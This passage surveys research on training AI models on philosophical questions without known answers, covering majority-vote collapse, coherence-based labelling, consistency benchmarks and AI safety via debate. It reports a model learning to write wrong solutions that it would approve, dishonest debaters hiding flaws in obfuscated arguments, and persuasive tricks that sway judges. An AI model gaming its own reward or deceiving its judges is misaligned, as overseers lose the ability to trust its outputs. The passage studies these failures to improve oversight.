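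The damage from training on majority votes can build up before anyone notices. *From the Inside Out* (2026) found that agreement among a model's attempts grew much faster when it trained on votes than when it trained on true answers. As agreement grows, less common answers disappear, including correct ones, and a vote cannot pick an answer that no attempt contains. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is named after this problem. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that, with a voting-based reward, the probability of the model's most likely answer approaches 1, even if that answer is wrong.

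Researchers have found ways to delay or prevent the collapse. In *Co-rewarding* (2025), the accuracy of majority labels rose briefly and then fell to zero, but labels from a slowly updated copy of the model kept improving. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes several other safeguards and notes that they still tie the reward to the model's own answers.

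Other remedies need some correct answers. Shafayat and colleagues suggest using a small set of solved problems to decide when to stop training. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model earned rewards by answering questions about its own solutions, and it eventually learned to write wrong solutions that it would approve. Supplying the true answers for 1% of the problems prevented this, but a developer training a model on philosophy doesn't have even that many. Adding some mathematics problems might stop the model from answering 0 to everything, but it would not show whether the verdicts on the pigs were getting better or worse.

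### Labels that fit together

Comparing a model's answers to related questions can catch some of these failures, because an answer repeated everywhere will often contradict itself somewhere. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, built a training method around this idea. Their algorithm, internal coherence maximisation, labels a set of claims as true or false without any human labels. It gives each complete set of labels, D, the score

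U(D) = α × Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled claims) − I(D)

where yᵢ is the label of claim xᵢ. The sum measures mutual predictability: it is high when a pretrained model that sees all the other claims with their labels finds each remaining label easy to guess. I(D) counts contradictions between labels, and α sets the balance between the two parts.

There are too many possible sets of labels to try them all, so the algorithm starts with a small number of random labels, typically eight. It then repeatedly picks a claim, gives it the label that the model rates most likely given the other labels, repairs any contradictions, and keeps the change if the score rises. To avoid getting stuck with early mistakes, it sometimes keeps a change that lowers the score, but does so less often as it runs.

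Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four claims:

- Lying is more harmless than honesty.
- Honesty is more harmless than lying.
- Hacking unit tests (small programs that check code) is more harmless than writing correct code.
- Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

Only one claim in each pair can be true, which leaves four possible sets of labels. The honest option wins both times in one set, and the dishonest option wins both times in another. Both sets have a clear pattern and no contradictions, so consistency narrows the choice without settling it. The algorithm prefers the honest pattern because the model has learned from human writing what people call harmless.

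The method works well on some tasks. A model tuned on these labels judged mathematical solutions with 77.0% accuracy, against 78.1% for one tuned on true labels. For common misconceptions, the figures were 90.9% and 92.0%. When the task was to choose the more helpful and harmless of two responses, the algorithm's labels led to 68.0% accuracy and crowdworkers' labels to 65.5%.

Wen and colleagues also designed a task to make the algorithm fail. They decided that the better of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun, and the algorithm did no better than guessing, because mentioning the sun was not part of the model's idea of a good poem. If the model's idea of a good philosophical argument is mistaken, the algorithm will draw out that mistaken idea.

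Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) explain in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* when such methods should succeed. They define the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of its joint probability, which is the probability of the first answer times that of the second given the first, and so on. They prove that a lower bound on accuracy is highest when the model supplying these probabilities most closely matches the source of the correct answers. They warn that a higher bound doesn't guarantee better results in practice. Still, the theorem helps explain why the method suits mathematics, since most written solutions to school problems are correct. We don't know how accurate human writing is on the question about the pigs.

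One of their preliminary experiments is encouraging for philosophy. They had GPT-5 write both honest solutions to hard mathematics problems and wrong solutions designed to be convincing. A tiny model that judged the solutions directly gave higher scores to the deceptive ones. When the same model measured how well solutions to related problems supported one another, the honest ones scored higher. A weak judge might similarly catch a deceptive philosophical argument by noticing, for example, that a claim about punishment conflicts with what its author says about free will. But errors in mathematics tend to contradict one another, whereas a philosophical system can be wrong throughout and still be consistent.

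Coherence methods should also leave a model less certain about contested claims than about arithmetic. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) mixed solutions to school mathematics problems with liberal and conservative claims about how society should be. They wanted extreme scores for the mathematics and scores near the middle for the politics. With every method they tried, the mathematics accounted for less than 60% of the variation in scores, so the models were about as confident about politics as about mathematics. They did not test Wen and colleagues' algorithm itself, but a related one that needs less compute. In another test, when the prompt asked which statements were factually correct, most of the methods sorted them by political leaning instead.

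### Testing consistency on conceptual questions

Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, measure consistency directly on philosophical and similar questions. Their benchmark ACCoRD, short for Assessment of Consistency in Conceptual Reasoning Domains, asks separate copies of a model for probabilities or for preference orderings and checks whether the replies obey a logical constraint. One constraint is

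P(A) ≥ P(A and B)

"A and B" can't be more probable than A alone, because A is true whenever A and B are both true. Suppose A is the claim that fish feel pain and B is the claim that fishing for sport is wrong. If one copy of the model gives A a probability of 50% and another gives "A and B" 60%, the model has made a mistake, which we can detect without knowing whether either claim is true.

The full dataset has nearly 14,000 constraints of 18 types. Language models wrote them and an automated process screened them. Cooper and colleagues then checked and approved 567 by hand, and only those count towards their combined index of conceptual reasoning. In August 2026, even the best models were well short of perfect consistency.

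Cooper and colleagues treat inconsistency as a warning that, by default, we can't trust a model's reasoning on the questions concerned, but consistency doesn't show that we can. A model that gave every claim a probability of 50% would satisfy the constraint about A and B, although it would fail on a question with three mutually exclusive answers, because its probabilities would add up to 150%. A dogmatic model could satisfy every law of probability by adopting one consistent theory and giving a probability of 100% to everything the theory implied and 0% to everything it ruled out. Rewarding consistency in training would therefore favour the dogmatic model over a thoughtful one that is sometimes inconsistent.

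### An inconsistency in population ethics

Population ethics is the study of how to compare outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. One of its best-known puzzles, from the philosopher Derek Parfit, shows the uses and limits of consistency checks. In the version below, a number measures how good each life is, and any life above zero is worth living.

| World | People | Total | Average |
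|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 at level 100 | 100,000 | 100 |
| A+ | the same 1,000 at level 101, and 999,000 others at level 1 | 1,100,000 | 1.1 |
| Z | the same 1,000,000 as in A+, all at level 2 | 2,000,000 | 2 |

Many people find each of these claims plausible:

1. A+ is better than A, since the original people are better off and the others have lives worth living.
2. Z is better than A+, since it has the same people, a higher total, a higher average and no inequality.
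3. If Z is better than A+ and A+ is better than A, then Z is better than A.
4. Z is not better than A, because a vast number of people with barely worthwhile lives doesn't make up for losing a thousand excellent ones.

The first three claims imply that Z is better than A, which contradicts the fourth. At least one of the four must therefore be false, but any three are consistent. Someone who cares only about total well-being ranks Z above A+ and A+ above A, and rejects claim 4. Someone who cares only about the average ranks A first, Z second and A+ last, and rejects claim 1. A person who thinks the best lives matter most can rank A+ first and reject claim 2. Some philosophers reject claim 3.

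The same holds for degrees of belief. Since at least one of the four claims is false, the probabilities that each is false must add up to at least 100%, so the probabilities that each is true can add up to at most 300%. A model that gives every claim 90% has a total of 360%, which is 60 points too high. It can lower all four claims to 75%, or cut any one of them to 30% and leave the other three at 90%. A consistency reward scores all these repairs equally. Training would probably produce whichever repair needed the smallest change to the model, and that depends on what people have written about population ethics.

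Finding the conflict is still useful, because someone who held all four claims now knows they must reject at least one and can look for the weakest. Deciding which to reject requires arguments about the claims themselves.

### Reflective equilibrium and the many coherent systems

One way to work through such conflicts is to seek reflective equilibrium between general principles and judgments about cases, a method that the political philosopher John Rawls made famous. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, it is the dominant method in moral and political philosophy. Qiu and colleagues explicitly connect it to coherence optimisation. A developer who rewards consistency could therefore claim to be automating what ethicists already do.

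The comparison is only partly right. Rawls's "wide" version of the method requires a person to consider rival principles and the arguments for and against them, ideally all of them, but a model can pass a consistency test without considering any objections. The encyclopedia quotes the philosopher Catherine Elgin's warning that the parts of a view may support one another only through a "judicious disregard for contravening considerations". Most versions also give some role to considered judgments. A person makes these when well informed, calm and with nothing to gain from the answer, and nobody has defined the equivalent conditions for a language model.

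People who follow the method properly may still reach different conclusions. Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, traces this objection back to early replies to Rawls. Some critics say that people who start from different judgments will keep many of their differences. Others say that even one person could reach different results by making the adjustments in a different order.

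Freivogel studied the objection with computer simulations. In one illustration, an agent begins with three judgments:

- A judge must not frame an innocent person to save five hostages.
- A bystander may divert a trolley so that it kills one person instead of five.
- A bystander must not push a man in front of the trolley to save the five.

The agent considers the principle that one must let five people die if saving them requires killing one. This fits the first and last judgments but forbids diverting the trolley. The simulation scores each possible outcome, giving 55% of the weight to how well the principle accounts for the judgments, 35% to how systematic it is and 10% to faithfulness to the starting judgments. With these weights, the agent keeps the principle and decides that diverting the trolley is wrong. Freivogel chose the weights because they often let the simulations reach a full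 equilibrium. Someone who valued the starting judgments more could reasonably look for a different principle.

In larger simulations with thousands of randomly generated sets of arguments, the process increased agreement but did not yield a unique result. Freivogel concludes that it can justify several views, but not just any view. This answers the objection that the method permits anything, but a developer still has to train a model towards one of the justifiable views or find a way to keep several.

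Language models can already make several coherent systems on request. Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026), in *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, used Wen and colleagues' algorithm to label survey answers as a Democrat, a Republican or a typical person from a given country would. They gave a model these labelled answers as examples and had it predict each group's majority opinion on new questions. On the American survey, the model was right 81.9% of the time with the algorithm's labels and 81.0% with the true ones. Equally accurate but less coherent labels lowered the score by about eight points.

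Here, "accurate" means matching the group's views. The same method and model recover the Democrats' views or the Republicans', depending on which group the prompt mentions. Where the parties contradict each other, they cannot both be right, and the coherence score gives no reason to choose either. If the prompt names no group, the starting point has to come from the model's training.

### When different models agree

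Agreement among several models might be better evidence than the consistency of one. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog suggests training a variety of AI systems and trusting their conclusions on the subjects where they converge. In a version proposed by the researcher Carl Shulman, superintelligent systems would have different "epistemic constitutions", or rules for forming beliefs. Some might trust intuitions about cases while others relied more on general theories, and they might differ in how much they valued simplicity. Bentham's Bulldog argues that if such different systems reached the same answer, this would be evidence that they were tracking the truth.

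How strong the evidence is depends on whether the systems make their mistakes independently. Suppose five models each answer two-option questions correctly 70% of the time, and all five agree on one. If their errors are independent, the probability that they are right is

0.7⁵ / (0.7⁵ + 0.3⁵) ≈ 98.6%

Now suppose that on half of the questions all five models follow the view that dominates their shared training text, which is also right 70% of the time, and that they reason independently on the other half. All five are right with probability 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.7⁵, or about 43%, and all five are wrong with probability 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.3⁵, or about 15%. When they agree, they are right about 74% of the time, which is hardly better than the 70% from asking one model. With fifty models, the figure falls to about 70%, because fifty independent reasoners would almost never be unanimous, so agreement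 almost always comes from the shared text.

Today's models probably resemble the second case more than the first. They learn from much of the same human writing, and David Freeborn found in a survey that they often agree on questions that divide philosophers. Mahbub and colleagues repeated their experiments with Llama, Qwen and OLMo models, which come from three developers. The method recovered most of the benefit of true labels in most of their tests, although it made the smallest OLMo model worse on three of the four datasets. Models from different developers can thus converge on what Democrats think and, with a different prompt, on what Republicans think. This shows they have absorbed similar information about people's opinions.

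Different epistemic constitutions would remove only some of this dependence, because they change how a system weighs an intuition but not where the intuition came from. If human writers tend to neglect the scale of a problem because they can't picture large numbers, a system that trusts intuitions and one that trusts theories built on those intuitions may both inherit the mistake. Bentham's Bulldog expects superintelligent systems to be free of such standard human biases. If they are, their agreement would be stronger evidence that they are right.

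Bentham's Bulldog also compares philosophy with biology, where anyone competent enough can see that evolution is true, and suspects that anyone competent enough in philosophy could likewise see that certain moral theories are true. But biologists' agreement rests on fossils and experiments that could have turned out differently. The blogger admits that even ideal philosophers may not converge, since an ideal Kantian and an ideal utilitarian might reason equally well and never agree.

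Developers could make convergence more informative by controlling what the models read. For example, they could train several models only on text from before Gettier's 1963 paper. If the models independently found counterexamples to the justified-true-belief theory of knowledge, they could not have copied them from Gettier. The models would still share the everyday concept of knowledge with the people who wrote the text. This helps when the question is what our concept of knowledge includes, but if most of those writers were wrong about pigs, the models could all learn the same error from them.

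## Debate and the search for counterexamples

In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a less capable judge, and training reinforces whatever wins. Because debate rewards one system for finding fault with another, it might expose a mistake that all the models share, which comparing their answers cannot do. Philosophers already correct one another in much this way, so a developer who could turn objections and replies into a training signal might not need answers known to be correct.

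### The rules of the game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a debate game as a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly. Two agents, Alice and Bob, see a question and each give an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A person decides which agent gave the most useful true information, and that agent wins while the other loses. Developers train the system by having it play against copies of itself, as with programs for chess and Go. After training, a user needs only the opening answer.

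"AI safety via debate" gives the example of choosing where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the traveller's new passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. If the debate had stopped after Bob's suggestion, the judge would have chosen Bali without thinking of the passport. Stopping after Alice's objection would have led the judge to choose Alaska without knowing about the express service. The debate ends when one agent gives up because it no longer expects to change the judge's mind.

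The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A liar must keep every later statement consistent with the lie, while the opponent needs to find only one weak point. If the claim is true, the best strategy for both agents is to tell the truth, and they may well give the same answer. Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show whether the claim holds for a given kind of question and judge.

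They also explain how a short debate can settle a question that the judge could never work through alone. Suppose the question is how many prime numbers are below one million. The true answer is 78,498, but Alice says 78,500. She must split her total into the number of primes below 500,000 and the number above. The two parts must add up to 78,500, so at least one of them is wrong, and Bob picks one that is wrong. Alice then splits that part in the same way. After about twenty rounds they are arguing about a single number, and the judge can check whether it is prime.

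In general, suppose a judge H can quickly decide whether a short argument about question q succeeds. With one statement x from Alice and one reply y from Bob, Alice can be sure of winning if

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y)

In words, there is a statement x such that, whatever Bob replies, the judge sides with Alice. Each further round adds another "there is" or "for every". Irving and colleagues prove that if the number of rounds can grow with the length of the question, debate with perfect play can answer any question in PSPACE, even though the judge only has to make a quick check. PSPACE is the very large class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes.

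But the proof assumes that the judge gets the last step right. In the prime example, the last step is a simple calculation. In a small experiment by Irving and colleagues, two programs argued about which handwritten digit an image showed, and a third program judged after seeing only six pixels. The judge was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random and 88.9% when the debaters chose them. A dishonest debater could choose misleading pixels but couldn't lie about whether a pixel was black or white.

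### Debating the pigs to the last step

Suppose Alice argues that medical experiments on pigs are wrong and Bob argues that they are permissible. Bob says that the experiments lead to treatments that save people's lives. Alice answers that nobody would allow the same experiments on a newborn baby, although a pig probably understands more. Bob replies that the baby will grow up. Alice points out that some babies have fatal illnesses and won't, and that nobody would allow experiments on them either. Bob says that they are still human, and that we owe more to members of our own species. Alice says that species is only a biological category and has no moral importance in itself.

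The debate has narrowed a large, vague question to a small, clear one, as it should: whether being human matters morally in itself. But the judge cannot check the answer as she could check whether a number is prime. She has to rely on her own intuition, and another judge's may differ.

Suppose 60 of 100 judges think that being human matters in itself. Bob then wins 60 of 100 debates, and this split becomes the training signal. It resembles the split among raters who compare two answers, except that the judges vote on a premise. This is an improvement, because without the debate some judges might never have considered the fatally ill babies and would have voted differently, but the signal still measures how common an intuition is.

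Training also teaches the debaters to steer towards intuitions that help them win. Alice loses most debates that end on the importance of being human, so she will learn to move the debate elsewhere. If 70% of judges agree that nobody should inflict severe pain for an uncertain benefit, she will do better by arguing about that. Bob will try to steer back. The debaters may end up arguing about whichever premise their judges feel most strongly about, even if it has little bearing on the original question.

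Irving and colleagues foresaw some of this. They say that someone could reasonably believe that debate works for telling cat photographs from dog photographs and still doubt that it works for complex moral questions. In particular, they ask whether people would give up mistaken moral sentiments in response to an argument. People tend to judge an argument by whether they already accept its conclusion, a habit that psychologists call belief bias. Irving and colleagues suggest a majority vote among several judges as one remedy. This would cancel out random errors, but with it Bob would win the debate about the pigs every time.

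They also suggest asking the judge for an opinion after each statement. If the judge is still switching sides at the end, the debate has failed to converge. This test needs no answer key, so a developer could run it on the debate about the pigs. However, two judges might settle firmly on opposite verdicts.

A debate also follows a single line of argument, which keeps it short, but many moral judgments depend on weighing several considerations, none of them decisive. Irving and colleagues propose letting one debater summarise all the evidence and the other challenge any part of the summary. They expect this to work perfectly when the considerations combine in a simple way, such as by addition, and are unsure about other cases. Ethicists disagree about whether moral reasons combine by addition.

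### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

A lie can be hard to refute even when the last step of the refutation is easy to check. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes the problem of obfuscated arguments, which had already appeared in debate experiments. A dishonest debater breaks an easy question into many hard subclaims, at least one of which is false. The opponent knows there is a flaw but cannot find it.

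For example, suppose Alice claims that a certain 600-digit number is prime, when it is actually the product of two 300-digit primes. She divides the possible factors into a thousand ranges and claims that each range contains no factors. Bob can run a quick test which shows that the number has factors but doesn't reveal them. He then knows that Alice is wrong, but to identify a false subclaim he would have to find a factor, which would take impossibly long with ordinary methods. If the rules let him challenge only one of the thousand subclaims, he will probably pick a true one and lose.

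In prover–estimator debate, Alice, the prover, breaks her answer into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, gives each one a probability. Alice must then pick one of his probabilities and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. In the example, Bob can give each of the thousand subclaims a probability of 99.9%, which means he expects about one of them to be false. If Alice doesn't know the factors either, she can't show that any particular probability is wrong, and she loses. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover without using much more computing power than the prover.

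This protection also excludes some correct arguments. Alice's argument needs all thousand subclaims to be true, so it is conclusive if each is certain but may be worthless if each has a probability of 99.9%. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call such arguments unstable, and their procedure rejects them. An honest prover therefore has to find an argument that still holds when the probabilities of its subclaims change slightly. Stability is hard to define, and the definition in the paper's first version led to an error in the main theorem. A version from July 2026 corrects the error.

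Many philosophical arguments would have trouble meeting this condition. If an argument needs ten premises, each with a probability of 95%, and we don't know how they depend on one another, the probability that all ten are true could be anywhere from 50% to 95%. If a critic lowers the probability of each premise to 90%, the range becomes 0% to 90%. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think people should be suspicious of arguments that are this sensitive to many imprecise judgments. That seems a good rule for philosophy too, though following it would sometimes mean rejecting a long argument that is sound.

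The theory also treats human judgment as an oracle, a source that gives one fixed answer to each basic question. The right answer to a debated question is whatever follows from the oracle's replies. But people who would take one box in Newcomb's problem and people who would take two may give different replies to the basic questions, which would make them different oracles. At best, each group would learn from debate what follows from its own intuitions, which would be useful but would not show which group is right.

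### Experiments with known answers

Researchers have mostly tested debate on questions with known answers. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) asked judges questions about science-fiction stories that the judges were not allowed to read. Two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo could read the story, and one argued for the right answer while the other argued for a tempting wrong one. For comparison, other judges questioned a single AI adviser that argued for the right answer half the time and the wrong one otherwise.

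Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, moved closer to the kind of question that divides people. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics, and had them judge disputed factual claims, such as whether homemade cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical ones. Experts had already checked each claim against scientific papers. Both studies compared how often judges chose the right answer:

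| Judges | Without help | With a single adviser | With a debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, in Khan and colleagues | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language models, in Khan and colleagues | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People, in Rahman and colleagues | 61–63% | 60% | 70% |

Khan and colleagues made AI systems more persuasive by generating several arguments each time and keeping the one that another model found most convincing. This made language-model judges more accurate when the systems debated each other, but less accurate when a single system advised them. The result is some of the best evidence that competition between persuasive systems can help judges reach the truth.

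In the COVID-19 study, people with mainstream views gained most from having a debate instead of one adviser. They switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 22.9% of sessions with a single adviser and 8.6% of sessions with a debate. Sceptics improved with both procedures, and the difference between the two could have been due to chance. So debate moved people with strong prior beliefs towards the truth, but by only about seven percentage points on average.

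A later experiment found that judges also respond to the style of an argument. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people each read a debate about a detective story and chose between the culprit and an innocent suspect. In most of the debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's arguments to make them longer, fill them with jargon, include logical fallacies or keep returning to an early piece of information. These changes moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right. The researchers kept only rewritten debates that had swayed at least one AI judge, so the result is better evidence of what a debater could achieve by searching for effective tricks than of what happens in ordinary debates. It is still relevant to training, because training a debater to win is also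 a search for effective tricks.

Khan and colleagues distinguish a debater's win rate, which is how often the judge picks its answer, from judge accuracy, which is how often the winning answer is correct. Measuring accuracy requires an answer key, which philosophy lacks, so only the win rate could be measured there. If the view that experiments on pigs are permissible won 58% of its debates, we would know only how convincing these judges found it.

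A developer can still detect some kinds of bad judging. The experiment with the detective stories measured a shift towards whichever side used the tricks, and this shift would be a fault even if nobody knew the culprit. The developer could run the same test on debates about the pigs, or change which side speaks first and see whether the verdicts change. Judges who passed these tests might still be wrong about the pigs.

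Even if debate helps with questions about stories and viruses, it may not help with ethics, because ethical debates can't always draw on the same kind of evidence. In Khan and colleagues' debates, a program marked every quotation that appeared in the story, so judges knew they could trust those quotations. In Rahman and colleagues' debates, the AI systems could cite sources about the claim. The debate about the pigs could draw on such evidence about what pigs feel, but not about whether being human matters in itself.

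### When the winner is not the one who is right

AI systems have become extremely persuasive, so the quality of the judging matters more than it did when Irving and colleagues proposed debate. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared AI systems with 56 elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, in text conversations with members of the public about British policy. The debaters could choose the topics, prepare in advance and win cash prizes. They moved people's opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the AI systems moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

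The AI systems' advantage seems to have come from giving more information. An AI system made about 37 checkable factual claims in a typical conversation. When the researchers limited it to the length and speed of human messages, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and people could barely tell which persuaders were making things up. Most of the effect had faded when the researchers followed up five to ten months later, but training uses the verdict people give on the day.

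These conversations had only one side, so they don't test debate. They do show that a judge provides little protection against false claims without an opponent, since the listeners accepted them almost as readily as true ones. In a debate, the opponent has to catch false claims. That is fairly easy when the claim is a statistic, because the opponent can produce the correct figure. If Alice uses "harm" in two senses, Bob may notice, but he then has to persuade the judge that the senses differ and that the difference matters. Strict word limits would at least stop either side from winning just by saying more.

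People could perhaps learn from experience which AI systems to trust. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, using questions on physics, probability and logic. Each participant discussed several questions with an AI adviser that argued either for the right answer every time or for the wrong one every time. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the good adviser 67% of the time and the bad one 21% of the time. When they did not see it, the figures were 38% and 48%, so being right gave the good adviser no advantage. Flattery was the tactic most often associated with success.

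A judge of philosophical debates is always in the second situation. She may hear a thousand debates without learning whether she picked the right side in any of them. The participants had only five conversations and faced one adviser at a time. An opponent who exposed the bad adviser's mistakes might have helped them, but the missing feedback would then have come from the opponent, and the judge would have had to decide whether to believe it.

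### The Counterexample Game

In a narrower form of debate, one philosopher proposes a definition, another describes a case that the definition gets wrong, and the first repairs it. Plato's Socrates, for example, challenges the definition of justice as paying back what one owes with the case of a friend who lends you a weapon, goes mad, and then demands it back. Philosophy graduate students sometimes play this as a game to pass the time, and in *The Counterexample Game*, Drucker and Mahowald (2026) had language models play it.

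They chose twenty concepts, ten nouns such as "friend" and "game" and ten verbs such as "lie" and "forgive". Drucker, a philosopher, wrote a simple starting definition for each. A friend, for instance, was "a person you like who also likes you". One copy of a model then wrote a counterexample, another copy revised the definition, and the two repeated these steps. In one set of games, Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model at the time, played both roles for ten rounds. In the other, three models from different developers (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) took turns at random for fifty rounds.

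The two researchers and three graduate students in philosophy judged sixty of the counterexamples from the early rounds of the Opus games. On average they accepted 32% as valid, while Opus accepted 60%. Of their 300 verdicts, 108 differed from Opus's, and in 96 of those the person rejected a counterexample that Opus had accepted.

Some cases were clear to everyone. One definition of a game was "an activity done for fun", and the counterexample was a stressed professional poker player who does not enjoy playing. All five people and Opus accepted the counterexample, because poker is still a game. Another definition required neighbours to live in close proximity, and the counterexample was a rural family whose nearest neighbour lives two miles away. Everyone rejected this counterexample, because two miles can be close in the countryside.

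Other cases were harder. One counterexample involved children playing make-believe without fixed rules. Four of the five people said that this isn't a game, but Opus accepted the counterexample, saying that developmental psychologists classify such play as a game. In another case, a mother tells her child "You left the milk out again", and the question is whether she is accusing the child even if leaving milk out isn't really wrong. Three people thought the case refuted the definition of "accuse", one thought the definition handled it correctly, and one thought the definition was ambiguous.

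Cohen's kappa measures how much two raters agree, with 0 meaning no more than chance and 1 meaning perfect agreement. It ranged from 0.10 to 0.38 between pairs of people and from 0.23 to 0.46 between each person and Opus. Opus therefore agreed with people about as well as they agreed with one another, but it was much more lenient. A lenient judge model is a hazard in training because it can reward a model for bad objections.

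The fifty-round games show what happens when the process continues. Opus did the judging here:

| | At the start | By the last round |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of a definition | 11 words | 95 words |
| Conciseness, out of 5 | 4.9 | 1.7 |
| Valid counterexamples | 48% | 9% |

Opus's accuracy ratings for the definitions rose slightly in the first two rounds and then stopped rising. This matters for interpreting the last row. Valid counterexamples become rarer when a definition improves, but by Opus's ratings the later definitions, which had become lists of special cases, were not improving.

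One likely reason is that the instructions asked for a counterexample in every round. A model that had run out of good ones would have to produce a bad one, and the next model would revise the definition to fix a fault that didn't exist. By the last round, Opus rejected about nine counterexamples in ten, and the human raters would probably have rejected even more. In the debate game, a player with nothing useful to add is supposed to give up. Letting the critic do the same in the Counterexample Game might produce shorter definitions.

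Drucker and Mahowald found that showing the models the full record of earlier counterexamples and repairs made no difference. They also tracked the parts of each definition in the Opus games and found that the models kept changing the definition without settling on what an expert is. For example, the requirement that an expert understand principles appeared and disappeared about four times in a typical game.

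Models might play better than these results suggest. Two of the three models in the fifty-round games were old, and Opus produced a larger share of valid counterexamples in its own games, where 69% of its counterexamples to the starting definitions were valid. Nobody trained a model on the game, so its value as a training signal is untested. No people played fifty rounds for comparison, and they might also have become tired and pedantic.

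Human philosophers have made progress over longer periods, and Drucker and Mahowald mention the literature on causation as an example. The record on knowledge is more mixed. Since Gettier's paper, philosophers have repaired the definition many times and still don't agree on one, but they have learned a good deal about the different ways a belief can be true by luck. Some concepts may have no exact definition, as Wittgenstein argued about games, in which case no number of repairs would be enough.

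### Debates that never finish

Wei Dai thinks this open-endedness is typical of philosophy and, in *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*, compares the subject to an interminable debate. Dai suggests that no fixed number of rounds may be enough, drawing on the theory of the debate game, where more rounds can settle harder questions.

This is a serious problem for debate as a training signal, because a developer has to stop the debate at some point to give a reward. Stopping after the third statement in the holiday example rewards the agent who proposed Alaska. In philosophy, the equivalent of the express passport service might be an objection that nobody will think of for another century. Training would then favour positions that look good after a few exchanges, including some whose weaknesses take a long time to explain.

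Irving and colleagues offer a partial answer, which is to let an agent say that a question is too hard to settle in the time available. The judge should reward the agent if it can defend this claim against an opponent who disagrees. "Too hard to settle" would be the honest answer to many philosophical questions. But they warn that debate becomes useless if the best strategy is always to argue that nobody can know anything for certain. Philosophical sceptics have been refining such arguments for more than two thousand years, and a well-trained debater would know them.

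Settling the question may be the wrong aim. A commenter on Dai's essay argued that philosophers are bad at finding answers but good at asking questions and dividing them into pieces that other sciences can work on. On this view, debate is important because it shows where to divide a question. Another commenter objected that physics grew out of philosophy, so philosophy has produced answers too. Neither view gives much reason to train a model on who won a debate.

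Cooper and colleagues also point out that few of the big philosophical debates have ended in agreement, but people on both sides often agree about which arguments are important, and textbooks mostly teach these arguments. Someone who follows the debate about the pigs may keep her original opinion and still learn that it depends on whether being human matters in itself. She also now has to answer the case of the fatally ill baby. Even if Dai is right that the debate has no natural end, she can still benefit from the part that has taken place.

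AI debates provide this benefit only if the debaters find considerations that the judge would not have thought of. In *The purpose of philosophical AI will be*, Noichl reported that debates between 2024 models were extremely stereotyped and mostly repeated stale points. He had more success using GPT-4o to extract 6,059 positions and arguments from 1,025 papers on the philosophy of AI and place the papers on a map that grouped those defending or attacking the same ideas. Models have improved enormously since then, but rewarding them only for winning could still produce stale debates, because a familiar point that most judges accept is safer than a new one they might not understand.

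A developer who wanted debates to expose important considerations would have to have each objection scored separately from the conclusion it supports, instead of rewarding whoever wins. Bob might deserve credit for a strong objection even if Alice eventually answers it, and Alice might deserve none for an irrelevant remark that sways the judge.

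## Rating arguments instead of conclusions

A developer can reward objections separately from conclusions only if people agree on how good an objection is. Cooper and colleagues think people often can, even when they disagree about the conclusion, because evaluating arguments on philosophical issues is less contentious and less subjective than evaluating conclusions. If they are right, ratings of arguments could provide some of the feedback that developers can't get by checking answers.

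One of their examples is utilitarianism, the theory that the right action is the one that produces the most well-being overall. Suppose someone defends it and two critics reply. The first says that our judgments about trolley cases seem to depend on more than consequences. The second says that the theory runs into trouble if the amount of well-being could be infinite. A utilitarian and an opponent can agree that both replies are sensible, that the first attacks something more central to the theory, and that the second is easier to make watertight because it relies less on intuition.

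The quality of a reply also depends on what it is replying to. If the defender had said that the theory applied only to finite worlds, the point about infinity would be nearly irrelevant. If she had already explained why she accepts some counterintuitive verdicts, repeating the trolley case would add little. Cooper and colleagues therefore have people rate each argument as a reply to a particular text. They also ask for several scores, because a narrow question, such as how central the disputed point is, can be easier to answer than whether the argument is good.

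The same approach could work for the question about the pigs. A short text might argue that medical experiments on pigs are permissible because they lead to treatments that save lives. A critic might reply that this reasoning would also permit the experiments on newborn babies. Someone who thinks the pig experiments are permissible can still admit that this is a serious problem for the text, because it gives no reason to treat babies differently. The objection would be weaker if the text had added that we owe more to members of our own species.

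### Positions, critiques and seven scores

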